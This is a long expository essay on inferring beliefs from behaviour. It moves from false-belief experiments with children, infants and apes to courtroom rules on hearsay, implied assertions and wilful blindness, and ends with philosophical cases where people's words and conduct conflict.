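Critics also doubt that surprise requires the concept of belief. A dog that finds its bowl empty may have expected food and then stopped expecting it, without thinking about its expectation. Young children are another problem for step 1. Three-year-olds talk and seem to believe many things, but most fail the standard tests of whether they understand that beliefs can be false. If they lack the concept of belief, Davidson's argument implies that a three-year-old who asks for the milk in the fridge doesn't believe there is milk there.

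Experiments can provide evidence about step 3. If an animal understood that someone else was mistaken, it would have learned without language the contrast that Davidson thought could be learned only through language.

### Why false beliefs make good tests

The cat was in the maple, so neither its scent nor the sight of it explains why the dog chose the oak. If the cat had been in the oak, the dog's barking would have been weaker evidence of a belief, since the dog might have been following the cat's scent. A good test puts the agent in a situation where a true belief and a false one would lead to different behaviour.

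In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others. In published comments on their paper, Dennett, Harman and Jonathan Bennett each suggested testing whether an animal can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Psychologists call this test a *false-belief task*.

Malcolm's example concerns the dog's belief about a cat. A false-belief task tests what a child or animal believes about another agent's belief. The child knows where an object is and, to pass, must expect someone else to look for it in the wrong place.

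### Maxi's chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known false-belief task in 1983. In the usual version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. The researcher then asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two stories of this kind. According to the summary in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged 4–6 and 86% of those aged 6–9. In only about 20% of the 4–6-year-olds' errors had the child forgotten where the object had been, so forgetting does not explain most of the mistakes.

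The children who answered correctly could usually use the belief in further reasoning. When the character later wanted to deceive a rival, they had to work out that he would direct the rival away from where he thought the object was, and so accidentally to where it really was. They also had to work out that he would send a friend to the original, wrong place. They got this right 85% of the time.

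With two cupboards, a child could still pass by following the rule that someone who did not see what happened will get it wrong, because the only wrong answer is the cupboard without the chocolate. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) describes a version with three boxes, where this rule leaves two possible answers. Children did not pass that version reliably until they were six or seven. Friedman and Petrashek argued in 2009 that children do not follow such a rule, so psychologists still disagree about when children start to understand false beliefs.

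### Infants who look longer

Questions about Maxi test a child's language as well as her understanding of other people. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used a test without words that relied on *violation of expectation*, the tendency of infants to look longer at events they did not expect.

Fifty-six infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and later reach back into it. Each infant then saw one of four events, which gave the woman a true or a false belief about where the toy was.

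| Condition | What happens | Where the toy is | Where she should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | She watches the empty yellow box move and return | Green | Green |
| True belief, yellow | She watches the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow |
| False belief, green | The toy moves to the yellow box while she cannot see | Yellow | Green |
| False belief, yellow | She watches the toy move to the yellow box, but does not see it return | Green | Yellow |

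Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and paused. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she did not believe the toy was. Simple rules cannot explain this. Infants who expected her to reach where the toy really was would have responded differently in both false-belief conditions, and infants who expected her to repeat her earlier search would have responded differently in both yellow conditions.

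Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants already understand, at least in a rudimentary way, that people act on beliefs that may be false. But they tested only seven infants in each combination of belief and reach, so replication by other laboratories was important.

### Failures to replicate

Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on these findings with 18-month-olds but could not reproduce them. The infants' looking times suggested no clear prediction about what a person with a false belief would do. The researchers considered whether their procedure was at fault, but also suggested that infants this age may track whether someone knows something without tracking *what* the person believes.

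Another method, *anticipatory looking*, records where infants look just before someone acts. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used it with 25-month-olds, who watched a woman about to reach through one of two windows for a ball. Most looked towards the window that matched her false belief. Kampis, Karman and colleagues (2021) note in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* that the data came from only 20 infants, ten in each of two conditions.

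In one of the two conditions, the woman sees the ball move from the first box to the second, then misses its removal. In the other, she sees it go into the first box but misses both the move and the removal. Later researchers have mostly replicated the condition in which she sees the move, but not the other. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, suggest this may be because people simply look at the last place the ball was. That is the second box in both conditions, but it matches the woman's belief only if she saw the ball move there.

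### ManyBabies 2

Dozens of laboratories joined ManyBabies 2, a project to test whether anticipatory looking is a reliable measure. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first main study, which included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The study compared agents' knowledge with ignorance and left false beliefs for later.

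Participants watched a cartoon in which a bear looks for a mouse. A forked tunnel leads to two boxes, and the mouse hides first in one and then in the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear sees the mouse change boxes. In the ignorance condition, the bear is behind a door and sees nothing the mouse does after the mouse enters the tunnel. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers recorded which exit participants looked at. Participants who track what the bear knows should look more at the exit leading to the mouse in the knowledge condition than in the ignorance condition.

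Zimmer (2025) gives the detailed results in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Of all looking at the two exits, the table shows the approximate share directed at the mouse's exit, calculated from the study's statistical estimates. A share of 50% would indicate no preference.

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
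| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers had predicted, which suggests that the cartoon can work as a test. The toddlers did the opposite. They had anticipated where the bear would go in the simpler practice scenes, so they could follow its goal, but they may have found the main scene too complicated. Adults often glanced back and forth between the bear and the mouse while the mouse changed boxes, whereas toddlers mostly watched the mouse and so may have missed what the bear saw.

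This result makes the early studies much weaker evidence that toddlers can attribute beliefs, because a far larger study with a similar method did not find that toddlers make even the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. It does not prove that they lack this ability, especially since the study did not test false beliefs.

### Apes and a man in a gorilla suit

Great apes had repeatedly failed false-belief tests that required them to choose between containers of food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used an anticipatory-looking test instead. They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, who could sip juice while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

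To hold the apes' attention, the researchers filmed fights between a man and someone in a King Kong suit. In one film, Kong hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches, then later leaves the scene while the man is away. The man returns and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks, and the researchers record which haystack the ape looks at first. In another film, Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes. In both films, Kong or the stone is gone before the man searches, so an ape cannot do well just by looking at where the hidden thing really is.

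| Film | Apes tested | Looked at either hiding place | Looked first where the man falsely believed it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Boxes | 30 | 22 | 17 |

If the apes looked at random, a result at least as uneven as the haystack result would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the box result less than 2% of the time. For the 29 apes who saw both films, the combined preference was clear. They also did well when the man had not seen the object move between hiding places, so a habit of looking at its last location would not explain their success.

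Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) reported supporting evidence in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*. Their test used how apes helped a person and did not depend on where the apes looked.

### The behaviour-reading objection

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has argued that experiments like these cannot show that an animal attributes mental states. An ape might reason that the man saw Kong hide in the left haystack, so he believes Kong is there, so he will go there. But the ape could make the same prediction using a rule about behaviour alone, such as "agents search for things where they last saw them". An ape that attributes a belief to the man must also connect what he saw to what he will do, so Povinelli thinks the belief adds nothing to the prediction.

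The philosopher Robert Lurz called this the *logical problem*. He pointed out that "saw" doesn't have to refer to a mental state either. An animal could notice a clear line between the man's eyes and the haystack without any idea that the man had a visual experience.

The results in the boxes film count strongly against the hypothesis that the apes looked at random. But if a mind-reading ape and a behaviour-reading ape are equally likely to look at a given box, the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1, so showing the same film to another thousand apes would not help to decide between them.

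The objection also applies to infants. Onishi and Baillargeon considered the rule that people search where they last saw things, but preferred to explain their result by saying that infants attribute beliefs. They did so partly because their other experiments suggested that infants can predict a search even when the person has to infer where the toy is. Attributing beliefs would explain all these cases, while an infant who relied on behaviour rules would need a separate rule for each kind of clue. Krupenye and colleagues conceded that a behaviour rule could in principle explain their result, but argued that it did not fit the wider evidence on apes.

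### Goggles, blindfolds and barriers

In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to separate these explanations. Each animal first wears goggles that look opaque from the outside but are see-through for some of the animals. The animals then watch somebody else wearing similar goggles. The wearer behaves identically for both groups, so any difference in what the animals expect must come from their own experience of the goggles.

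Senju and colleagues used this idea with 18-month-olds in 2011. Some infants wore an ordinary blindfold, and others wore a trick one they could see through. Both groups then watched a film in which a woman put on a blindfold before someone removed a toy. Only infants who had worn the ordinary blindfold looked in anticipation towards the place where she had last seen the toy.

Kano and colleagues adapted the test for 47 apes. They showed each ape objects disappearing behind a white barrier. Some apes saw an opaque barrier, and others saw one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched a film in which Kong hid an object in a box and the man stepped behind a similar barrier. Kong moved the object to a second box and then took it away. Apes who had learned that the barrier was opaque should expect the man to have a false belief about where the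 object was, while those who had learned that it was see-through should expect him to know that the object was gone.

Only 30 apes looked at either box while the man was reaching between them. The 13 in the opaque group looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object, and the 17 in the see-through group showed no significant preference. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the apes' *first* looks, the main measure in 2016, did not differ reliably between the groups.

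This is harder to explain with the original rule, since every ape saw the man do the same things. But Lurz's version of the objection still applies, because the apes may have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight and then applied a rule about lines of sight to the man. Kano and colleagues accept that further tests are needed, but reply that the apes must at least have learned how the barrier affected them and applied this to someone else.

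Infants and animals may also do something between reading behaviour and attributing full beliefs. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that infants, and perhaps apes, keep track of where an agent last encountered each object. Infants or apes relying on this minimal system would pass tests about location but fail tests in which someone mistakes one object for another. A test in which a person mistakes a toy duck for a toy rabbit could therefore reveal more than another filmed location test with two boxes.

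### Chimpanzees who change their minds

Whether a chimpanzee has beliefs is a separate question from whether it attributes beliefs to *others*, unless Davidson's step 1 is right. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied chimpanzees' own beliefs by giving them conflicting evidence about where food was. The chimpanzees wanted the food throughout, so a change in their choice probably reflected a change in where they expected it to be.

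404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes a study in which chimpanzees used clues to choose a box. A rattle from a box was a weak clue, and seeing a treat was a strong one. Chimpanzees who had chosen a box based on a weak clue tended to switch when they got a strong clue about another box. If the strong clue came first, they usually kept their choice. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched in both cases.

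The last of the five experiments tested what they would do if their evidence turned out to be misleading. Feedbagel's *Chimpanzee cognitive study shows ability to process conflicting evidence and change decisions* describes the procedure:

1. The chimpanzee hears a rattle from the first container.
2. It sees a trail of peanuts leading to the second container.
3. It picks the first container, presumably because the rattle seems to be better evidence.
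4. A researcher takes a rock out of the first container, which suggests that the rock made the noise.

The rattle is now poor evidence of food, so the chimpanzee should switch to the second container. Suppose it began with a credence of 0.5 in each container, and the rattle favoured the first by 4 to 1 while the peanuts favoured the second by 2 to 1. Its credence in the first container would be 0.67. Once it learns that a rock made the rattle, only the peanuts count as evidence, and its credence in the first container falls to 0.33.

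According to Particle News' *Study finds chimpanzees revise beliefs when stronger evidence emerges*, 20 chimpanzees made choices that fitted the evidence in about 80% of trials. They also revised their choices when later information undermined an earlier clue. In comments on ScienceAlert, Schleihauf argued that this shows the chimpanzees were aware of *why* they held a belief.

A more cautious reading is that the chimpanzees adjusted how strongly they expected food in each container, and even that is good evidence of belief. Or they might simply avoid containers that have held rocks. To check, a researcher could remove a rock from a container where a chimpanzee has already seen food. The rock would not undermine what it saw, so a chimpanzee that weighs its reasons should stay with the container, while one that avoids rocks should leave it.

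### Designing a test for Malcolm's dog

The same methods could turn Malcolm's story into an experiment. A researcher could pull a toy cat along a wire towards the oak, then make it swerve into the maple. In half the trials, a screen would hide the swerve from the dog. The dog would be equally keen to catch the toy with or without the screen, so if it barked at the oak only when the screen was up, the difference would come from what it had seen, not from what it wanted.

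She would also need to test explanations that do not involve belief. A dog following a scent should go to the maple whether or not the screen is up. It is harder to rule out that the dog follows a simple rule of running to wherever it last saw a cat heading, because it would then behave like a dog with a belief. She could add trials in which the screen hides the swerve but the toy then miaows from the maple. A dog that believed the cat was in the oak would have a reason to change its mind, while a dog following the rule should keep barking at the oak.

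Before starting, she should *pre-register* her prediction by publicly recording what she expects and how she will measure it. Otherwise she could later choose whichever measure best supported her prediction, such as which tree the dog went to first or which one it barked at longest. In the barrier experiment with apes, for example, first looks and looking times gave different results.

A journal accepted the plan for ManyBabies 2 before the main data collection began. When the toddlers did the opposite of what the plan predicted, the researchers suggested that the toddlers had realised the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a signal. They called this speculation and proposed testing it with less cooperative characters. Without a pre-registered prediction, it would have been tempting to present the explanation as a discovery about how much toddlers understand.

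## Treating conduct as evidence in court

A court has to infer what people believed from whatever they happened to do, because it cannot run events again with a screen in place, as a researcher could with Malcolm's dog. A mistake may deprive someone of an inheritance or send them to prison for years. Courts and legislatures have therefore made rules about which conduct can count as evidence and what it can be evidence of. Many of their disagreements go back to a dispute over the will of a Lancashire landowner.

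### The letters to John Marsden

John Marsden, the owner of Hornby Castle, died in 1826 and left land to his steward, George Wright. Marsden's cousin, Admiral Tatham, claimed that Marsden had never had the mental capacity to make a will. According to the law report of *Wright v Doe dem. Sandford Tatham* (Exchequer Chamber, 1837), Tatham's witnesses swore that Marsden could count only to a very small number and wanted protection when he passed a pig, while Wright's witnesses recalled a courteous host with a good memory.

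Wright also produced three old letters to Marsden from people who had since died. A cousin wrote from America in 1784 about his voyage. In 1786 a vicar advised Marsden to have his attorney handle a dispute with the parish, and in 1799 a clergyman called Ellershaw thanked him for a post. All three wrote to Marsden as if he was sane, though none of them said so, and Wright wanted the jury to conclude that they were right.

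The Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, held that the jury could not consider the letters unless other evidence connected them with something Marsden had done. If he had sent the vicar a sensible reply, for example, the jury could have judged his mind from his own conduct. The House of Lords agreed in 1838.

Baron Parke, one of the appeal judges, pointed out that the jury could not have considered a note from the vicar saying that Marsden was sane, because the vicar had not said so on oath. Parke thought it would be odd to admit the same opinion just because the vicar had implied it instead of stating it. He applied this reasoning to conduct without words, using the example of a captain who examined every part of a ship and then set sail in it with his family. If the ship was lost and a court had to decide whether it had been seaworthy, Parke thought the captain's conduct should also be inadmissible,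 because it amounted to a statement that the ship was sound. Lawyers call such a supposed statement an *implied assertion*.

### From conduct to belief, and from belief to fact

The captain's conduct supports a conclusion about the ship only through two inferences, which Moylan (2004), in *Erik Stoddard v. State of Maryland*, sets out:

1. The captain sailed in the ship, so he believed it was seaworthy.
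2. He believed it was seaworthy, so it was.

Either inference can fail. The captain may have known the ship was rotten but sailed anyway to escape something worse on land, or he may have missed the rot and believed the ship was sound. In Parke's example, the captain's decision to bring his family mainly supports the first inference, since few people would take their children to sea in a ship they expected to sink, and his inspection mainly supports the second.

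Suppose a court is 95% sure that the captain believed the ship was sound. If captains who believe this after a full inspection are right 90% of the time, and 20% of ships that their captains doubt are sound anyway, the probability that the ship was sound is:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.87

If he had not inspected the ship, and such beliefs were right only 60% of the time, the answer would fall to 0.58, even though the court could be just as sure of what he believed.

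The first inference is questionable for Ellershaw's letter. According to one witness, Ellershaw once mentioned at a party that Marsden could not play whist, and Marsden played a simpler game with some children at a side table instead. If this is true, the letter may show only that Ellershaw was grateful and polite.

Sometimes a court needs only the first inference, because the dispute is about what someone believed. In *Twist & Ors v R*, the English judge Hughes (2011) explains that messages showing only that their senders held an opinion are not generally evidence that the opinion is true. But they are admissible if the question is whether the senders held it.

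### Why courts distrust assertions

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as evidence that what it states is true. Whether a remark is hearsay therefore depends on what someone uses it to prove. In Moylan's example, a witness says that his brother told him by telephone, "It is raining in London." The brother's remark is hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that it was raining, but not if she uses it to prove that the brother was alive.

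Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. A witness in court takes an oath, answers questions from the other side and speaks in front of the people who decide whether to believe her. Lloret (2021), in *Assertion and Hearsay*, adds that assertions tend to persuade people, so a jury may have trouble resisting a false one without these safeguards.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Baldree* (2013) lists four dangers of hearsay: the speaker's perception, memory, narration and sincerity. The table applies them to Parke's captain.

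| Danger | The captain says, "The ship is sound" | The captain sails in it with his family |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | He may be lying to attract passengers. | He is unlikely to risk his family's lives to mislead anyone. |
| Narration | He may mean only that it is sound enough for the coast. | He says nothing to misunderstand, but he may have had another reason to sail. |
| Perception | He may have missed the rot. | He may have missed the rot. |
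| Memory | He may have forgotten a leak. | He may have forgotten a leak. |

Conduct like the captain's greatly reduces the risk of a lie but does little to reduce the risk of an honest mistake. Such mistakes matter less to an observer who only wants to know what the captain believed, because a captain who missed the rot still believed the ship was sound.

### The callers who asked for drugs

In the 1980s, police found drugs at the home of a man called Kearley and had to prove that he intended to supply them. While officers were there, more than a dozen people phoned or came to the door asking for drugs. None of these people testified, but the officers described the requests to the jury, which convicted Kearley.

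In 1992 the House of Lords ruled three to two that the jury should not have heard about the requests. According to a digest of the case, *Regina v Kearley*, the majority held that the requests were evidence of the callers' state of mind, which was not an issue at the trial. If the prosecution used them to prove that Kearley was a supplier, they were implied assertions of that fact, and the hearsay rule covered implied assertions as well as express ones.

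Lord Bridge voted with the majority but recognised the argument on the other side. In a passage quoted by Hughes, he wrote that the motives behind such words and conduct have nothing to do with any intention to mislead, which makes them "in that sense, self authenticating". For example, a man who phones to ask for amphetamines is trying to get the drug, not to convince anyone that Kearley sells it. But Lord Bridge thought it was too late for judges to change the rule.

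### Asking what the speaker was trying to do

Parliament changed it instead. Section 115 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, in *Part 11 Evidence*, limits the hearsay rules to matters that the speaker meant to make someone believe, or meant a person or machine to act on as true. Hughes turned this into a procedure:

1. Identify the fact that the evidence is supposed to prove.
2. Ask whether the message states that fact. If not, it is not hearsay.
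3. If it does, ask whether one of the sender's purposes was to make somebody believe the fact or act on it as true. The message is hearsay only if the answer is yes.

One part of a message can be hearsay when another part is not. Suppose a buyer for a chain store calls a manufacturer to order breakfast cereal. The order is evidence that the manufacturer makes cereal, but it is not hearsay, because both of them already know this and the buyer is not trying to make the manufacturer believe it. If the buyer adds that his shops have sold five tons, hoping to hurry the delivery, he does want the manufacturer to believe him. That statement would be hearsay if a lawyer used it to prove the sales.

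One of the appeals before Hughes concerned an alleged armed robbery in which the defendants denied having a gun. On the morning of the alleged robbery, one of them had received a text that began "Need dat gun today". The sender wanted the gun and was not trying to convince the defendant that he had one. The court allowed the text as evidence that the defendants had a gun, because their having one was what Stalnaker would call common ground between the sender and the recipient.

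The same reasoning applies to notes that people write only for themselves. A man who saves a telephone number under a friend's name is not trying to persuade anyone that the number is the friend's, so the entry is not hearsay.

### Rule 801(a) in the United States

The US Federal Rules of Evidence reach a similar result by defining a "statement" in Rule 801(a) as a spoken or written assertion, or nonverbal conduct that the person intended as an assertion. The drafting committee's notes, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 801*, explain that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one". A robbery victim who points at a suspect in a line-up makes a statement, but a pedestrian who opens an umbrella does not, even though a witness indoors could infer that it was raining.

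Parke's captain therefore makes no statement by sailing, though he might make one by parading his family on deck to reassure nervous investors. The party who claims that he intended to make a statement must prove it, and the committee's notes say that courts should resolve doubtful cases in favour of admitting the evidence.

Questions are harder to classify. Moylan argues that most of them assert nothing, but that "Did you know Scott stole my car?" clearly asserts that Scott stole it. The speaker presupposes the theft in order to tell the listener about it, whereas someone who asks a dealer for drugs presupposes only what both of them already know.

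### Sincere, but ambiguous or mistaken

Critics object that removing the risk of a lie leaves the other dangers in place. A Maryland murder trial shows how serious they can be. Erik Stoddard was accused of killing a three-year-old girl. The girl's eighteen-month-old cousin was in the house that day and later asked her own mother, "Is Erik going to get me?"

Nobody would suspect a child of that age of making up evidence. But the prosecution needed the jury to infer from her question that she was afraid of Stoddard, that he had done something to frighten her, and that this was the fatal attack. She might have been afraid of him for another reason. Moylan held that her question was not an assertion and so not hearsay. Maryland's highest court reversed that decision in *Stoddard v. State* (Raker, 2005), holding that words can assert a proposition even if the speaker did not intend to communicate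 it. Lloret notes that the court has since retreated from this view.

The Supreme Court of Canada also treats implied assertions like express ones. After police arrested a man called Baldree, an officer answered his phone and spoke to someone who wanted drugs delivered. The caller gave his address, but the police never tried to interview him. The court ordered a new trial because the prosecution had not shown that this single call was reliable enough to admit. Justice Moldaver, who agreed with the result, reasoned that the caller may have sincerely believed that Baldree was a dealer, but that nothing showed why he believed it or whether he was right.

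Moldaver thought several calls would have been different from one, because many callers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one call is five times as probable when the phone's owner is a dealer as when he isn't, three independent calls are 125 times as probable. But if all three callers got the number from the same practical joker, the second and third calls add very little evidence.

The American textbook *McCormick on Evidence* answers the critics by treating lies and honest mistakes differently. As Moylan reports, it argues that the chance of an honest mistake should affect how much weight a jury gives to conduct, not whether the jury hears about it. This approach seems better when a jury can see what might have gone wrong. It is less convincing for a single anonymous call, where the jury cannot find out how the caller got his information.

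### When failing to deny counts as accepting

People can also accept someone else's statement without repeating it. Lawyers call this an *adoptive admission*. Rule 801(d)(2)(B) allows a court to use a statement against a party who "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true". The party may do this by saying "That's right", or by saying nothing when an innocent person would have objected. American courts generally require evidence that the party:

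- heard and understood the accusation
- knew enough about the subject to deny it
- was free to reply
- was in a situation where a person who thought the accusation false would naturally have denied it.

The last condition, like the calculation for silence, depends on how probable the silence would be if the person rejected the claim. Two English cases about broken promises of marriage show how much this probability varies with the setting. In *Bessela v Stern* (1877), a woman told a man to his face that he had always promised to marry her. He did not deny it, but offered her money to go away, and the court accepted this as support for her claim. In *Wiedemann v Walpole* (1891), the man had left a woman's letters unanswered. The court held that this did not support her claim, because people often ignore such letters even when the accusations in them are false.

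Silence in front of the police is a weaker sign of acceptance, since a suspect may be following a lawyer's advice. In *Doyle v Ohio* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a defendant's silence against him after police had told him that he had a right to remain silent. In English law, however, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a jury draw an inference if a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he could reasonably have been expected to mention to the police. The usual inference is that he invented the fact later, but the jury may not convict him on that inference alone.

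### Wilful blindness

A suspect may also deliberately avoid finding out whether something is true. The courier from the beginning of this report might strongly suspect that his suitcase contains drugs and keep it shut so that he can say he never knew. Courts call this *wilful blindness* and often treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, copied it and sold the copies to American companies. It also asked a lawyer to check whether the product infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design, and he found no infringement.

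SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and that it has two requirements:

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The first requirement is about what the defendant actually believed, so it is not enough that a sensible person would have been suspicious. The Court did not say how high the probability has to be. The table applies the Court's distinctions to the courier.

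| What the courier thinks and does | Legal description |
|---|---|
| He opens the case and sees the drugs. | Knowledge |
| He thinks it very probably contains drugs and makes sure he does not find out. | Wilful blindness |
| He knows there is a substantial risk of drugs and carries it anyway. | Recklessness |
| He suspects nothing, although he should have. | Negligence |

The Court inferred from Pentalpha's conduct that the company believed SEB's fryer was probably patented. Pentalpha had copied the fryer because it thought SEB's technology would be valuable in the American market. Its chief executive held US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no US patent markings, and the company chose a foreign model to copy. The Court could see no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge of a patent later.

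Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not stretch a law that requires knowledge to cover it. His objection does not affect the inference about belief, since a defendant can think something is very probably true without knowing it.

Avoiding information can be as ambiguous as any other conduct. A courier may have kept a suitcase shut because it was locked, or because he does not look through other people's belongings. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the courier had accepted £5,000 to carry it and had asked its owner not to tell him what was inside.

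## Judging cases where words and conduct disagree

Most conflicts between words and conduct have an ordinary explanation, so an observer should look for one before attributing anything unusual to the agent. For example, a courier who avoids opening the suitcase he carries has an obvious reason to lie about what he suspects is inside. Other people have no such reason and mean what they say, but still act as if they believed the opposite.

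### Ordinary explanations to rule out

Nadia tells her colleagues that cycling to work is as safe as driving. She owns a bicycle and lives two miles from the office, but she drives every day. An observer might conclude that she really thinks cycling is dangerous. The table gives five other full or partial explanations to check first.

| Explanation | How it might apply to Nadia | How to check |
|---|---|---|
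| Insincerity | She sits on a committee that promotes cycling and says what the others expect. | Listen to what she tells her daughter, who wants to cycle to school. |
| A different desire | She likes listening to the radio in the car. | See whether she cycles when the radio is broken. |
| Weakness of will | She resolves every night to cycle, then gives in to the warm car. | See whether she regrets driving, and whether she rides calmly once she has set off. |
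| Forgetting | She meant to cycle today but picked up the car keys out of habit. | Remind her and see what she does. |
| A change of mind | She praised cycling in April and saw a bad accident in June. | Ask her again now. |

Insincerity includes expressive responding, which means answering out of loyalty. If Nadia is insincere or has changed her mind, the observer can attribute to her a single belief that differs from the one she stated.

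Weakness of will is harder to separate from a real conflict. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests looking at how widely the "weak" behaviour spreads, and especially whether it affects the person's other judgements. If Nadia's only lapse is taking the warm car, she can still believe cycling is safe. But if she also forbids her daughter to cycle and assumes that any colleague who arrives late by bicycle has had an accident, a dislike of cold mornings doesn't explain her behaviour.

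### Juliet, Ben and Geraldine

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who says that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the research, finds the case for equality convincing and argues for it passionately. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A clever remark surprises her more if a black student makes it, and her bias affects her marking. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence before she believes that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

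Juliet is sincere, wants to be fair, and reaffirms her view whenever she thinks about it, but her reactions stay the same, so none of the ordinary explanations fits her.

Ben, who is forgetful, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and he realises at once that he must take another route. On each of the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge. He also forgets to leave early, and asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop. Afterwards he could naturally say either "I knew the bridge was closed" or "I forgot the bridge was closed".

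Geraldine, an example from Schwitzgebel's earlier paper on belief, deceives herself about her teenage son Adam, who smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has a similar problem. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back.

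Philosophers have given four main verdicts on cases like these.

### The case for believing what she says

According to *intellectualism* about belief, Juliet believes what she sincerely says and consciously judges. Aaron Zimmerman argued that it would be strange to call someone like her ignorant of the truth about the races, or to try to reform her with further arguments, since she already accepts the arguments.

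Tamar Gendler defended a similar verdict with the example of a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. The visitor knows the glass will hold and says so, but trembles, sweats and hurries across. Gendler says he believes he is safe but *alieves* that he is in danger. An alief is an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a certain way to how things appear. Aliefs are typically automatic and emotional, and can persist when the person knows the appearance is misleading.

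Gendler denied that aliefs are beliefs because she thought a belief must be open to immediate revision when the evidence changes. The visitor would stop saying the glass was safe if an engineer told him it had cracked, but hearing again how strong it is does not stop him trembling. By the same test, Juliet's belief is the view she would revise if the research changed, and her surprise at clever black students comes from an alief.

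Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that speech is no more intelligent than other conduct. What people say often responds badly to evidence:

- A baseball fielder watches the ball and runs to the right spot, but cannot say where it will land.
- A teenager says that he needn't work hard to get a good job. He would change his mind if his friends told him otherwise, but not if his family told him the same thing.
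- A student sees a watertight proof that some infinities are larger than others, and accepts the result only after rereading it many times.

Thinking before speaking can make a person's answer less accurate. In a 1999 experiment, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than experts who did not.

Automatic reactions can change in response to evidence. The visitor might stop trembling after jumping on the glass a few times. A 2008 study found that white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased on an implicit measure over time, a change that being told about equality may not produce.

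Intellectualists have also argued that only the states behind speech combine freely in reasoning. Marley-Payne answers that many people who can spell "deny" cannot say whether any four-letter English word ends in "eny". He contrasts this with a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final, when Roger Federer hit several shots to one side to draw Rafael Nadal there, then attacked the other side. Federer combined what he knew about his opponent with what he could see, too fast for conscious deliberation.

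An intellectualist can accept these examples and claim only a difference of degree. Schwitzgebel agrees with Marley-Payne's conclusion, but concedes in a commentary on the paper that considered judgements might still turn out to be substantially more responsive to evidence. Keith Frankish, the other commentator, thinks such judgements typically change faster and respond better to verbal evidence. If so, an argument would change what Juliet says more easily than how she marks. It is less clear why only what she says should then count as a belief.

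### The case for believing what she acts on

David Hunter concluded the opposite, that people like Juliet believe the races are *not* equally intelligent, because he held that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were so. He called such beliefs "alienated" because the person thinks they are false and wishes she did not have them.

This view fits what Juliet's students might say. If she has marked two black students unfairly, one might tell the other that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people, even though he has heard her argue for equality and knows that she means it. His remark seems perfectly reasonable, but an intellectualist has to say that he is wrong.

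But Juliet's conduct is mixed. As Frankish notes, she might campaign for rules to make marking fair and follow them willingly. Her arguing for equality is also conduct. If believing something means acting and reacting as if it were true, much of her behaviour is evidence that she believes what she says.

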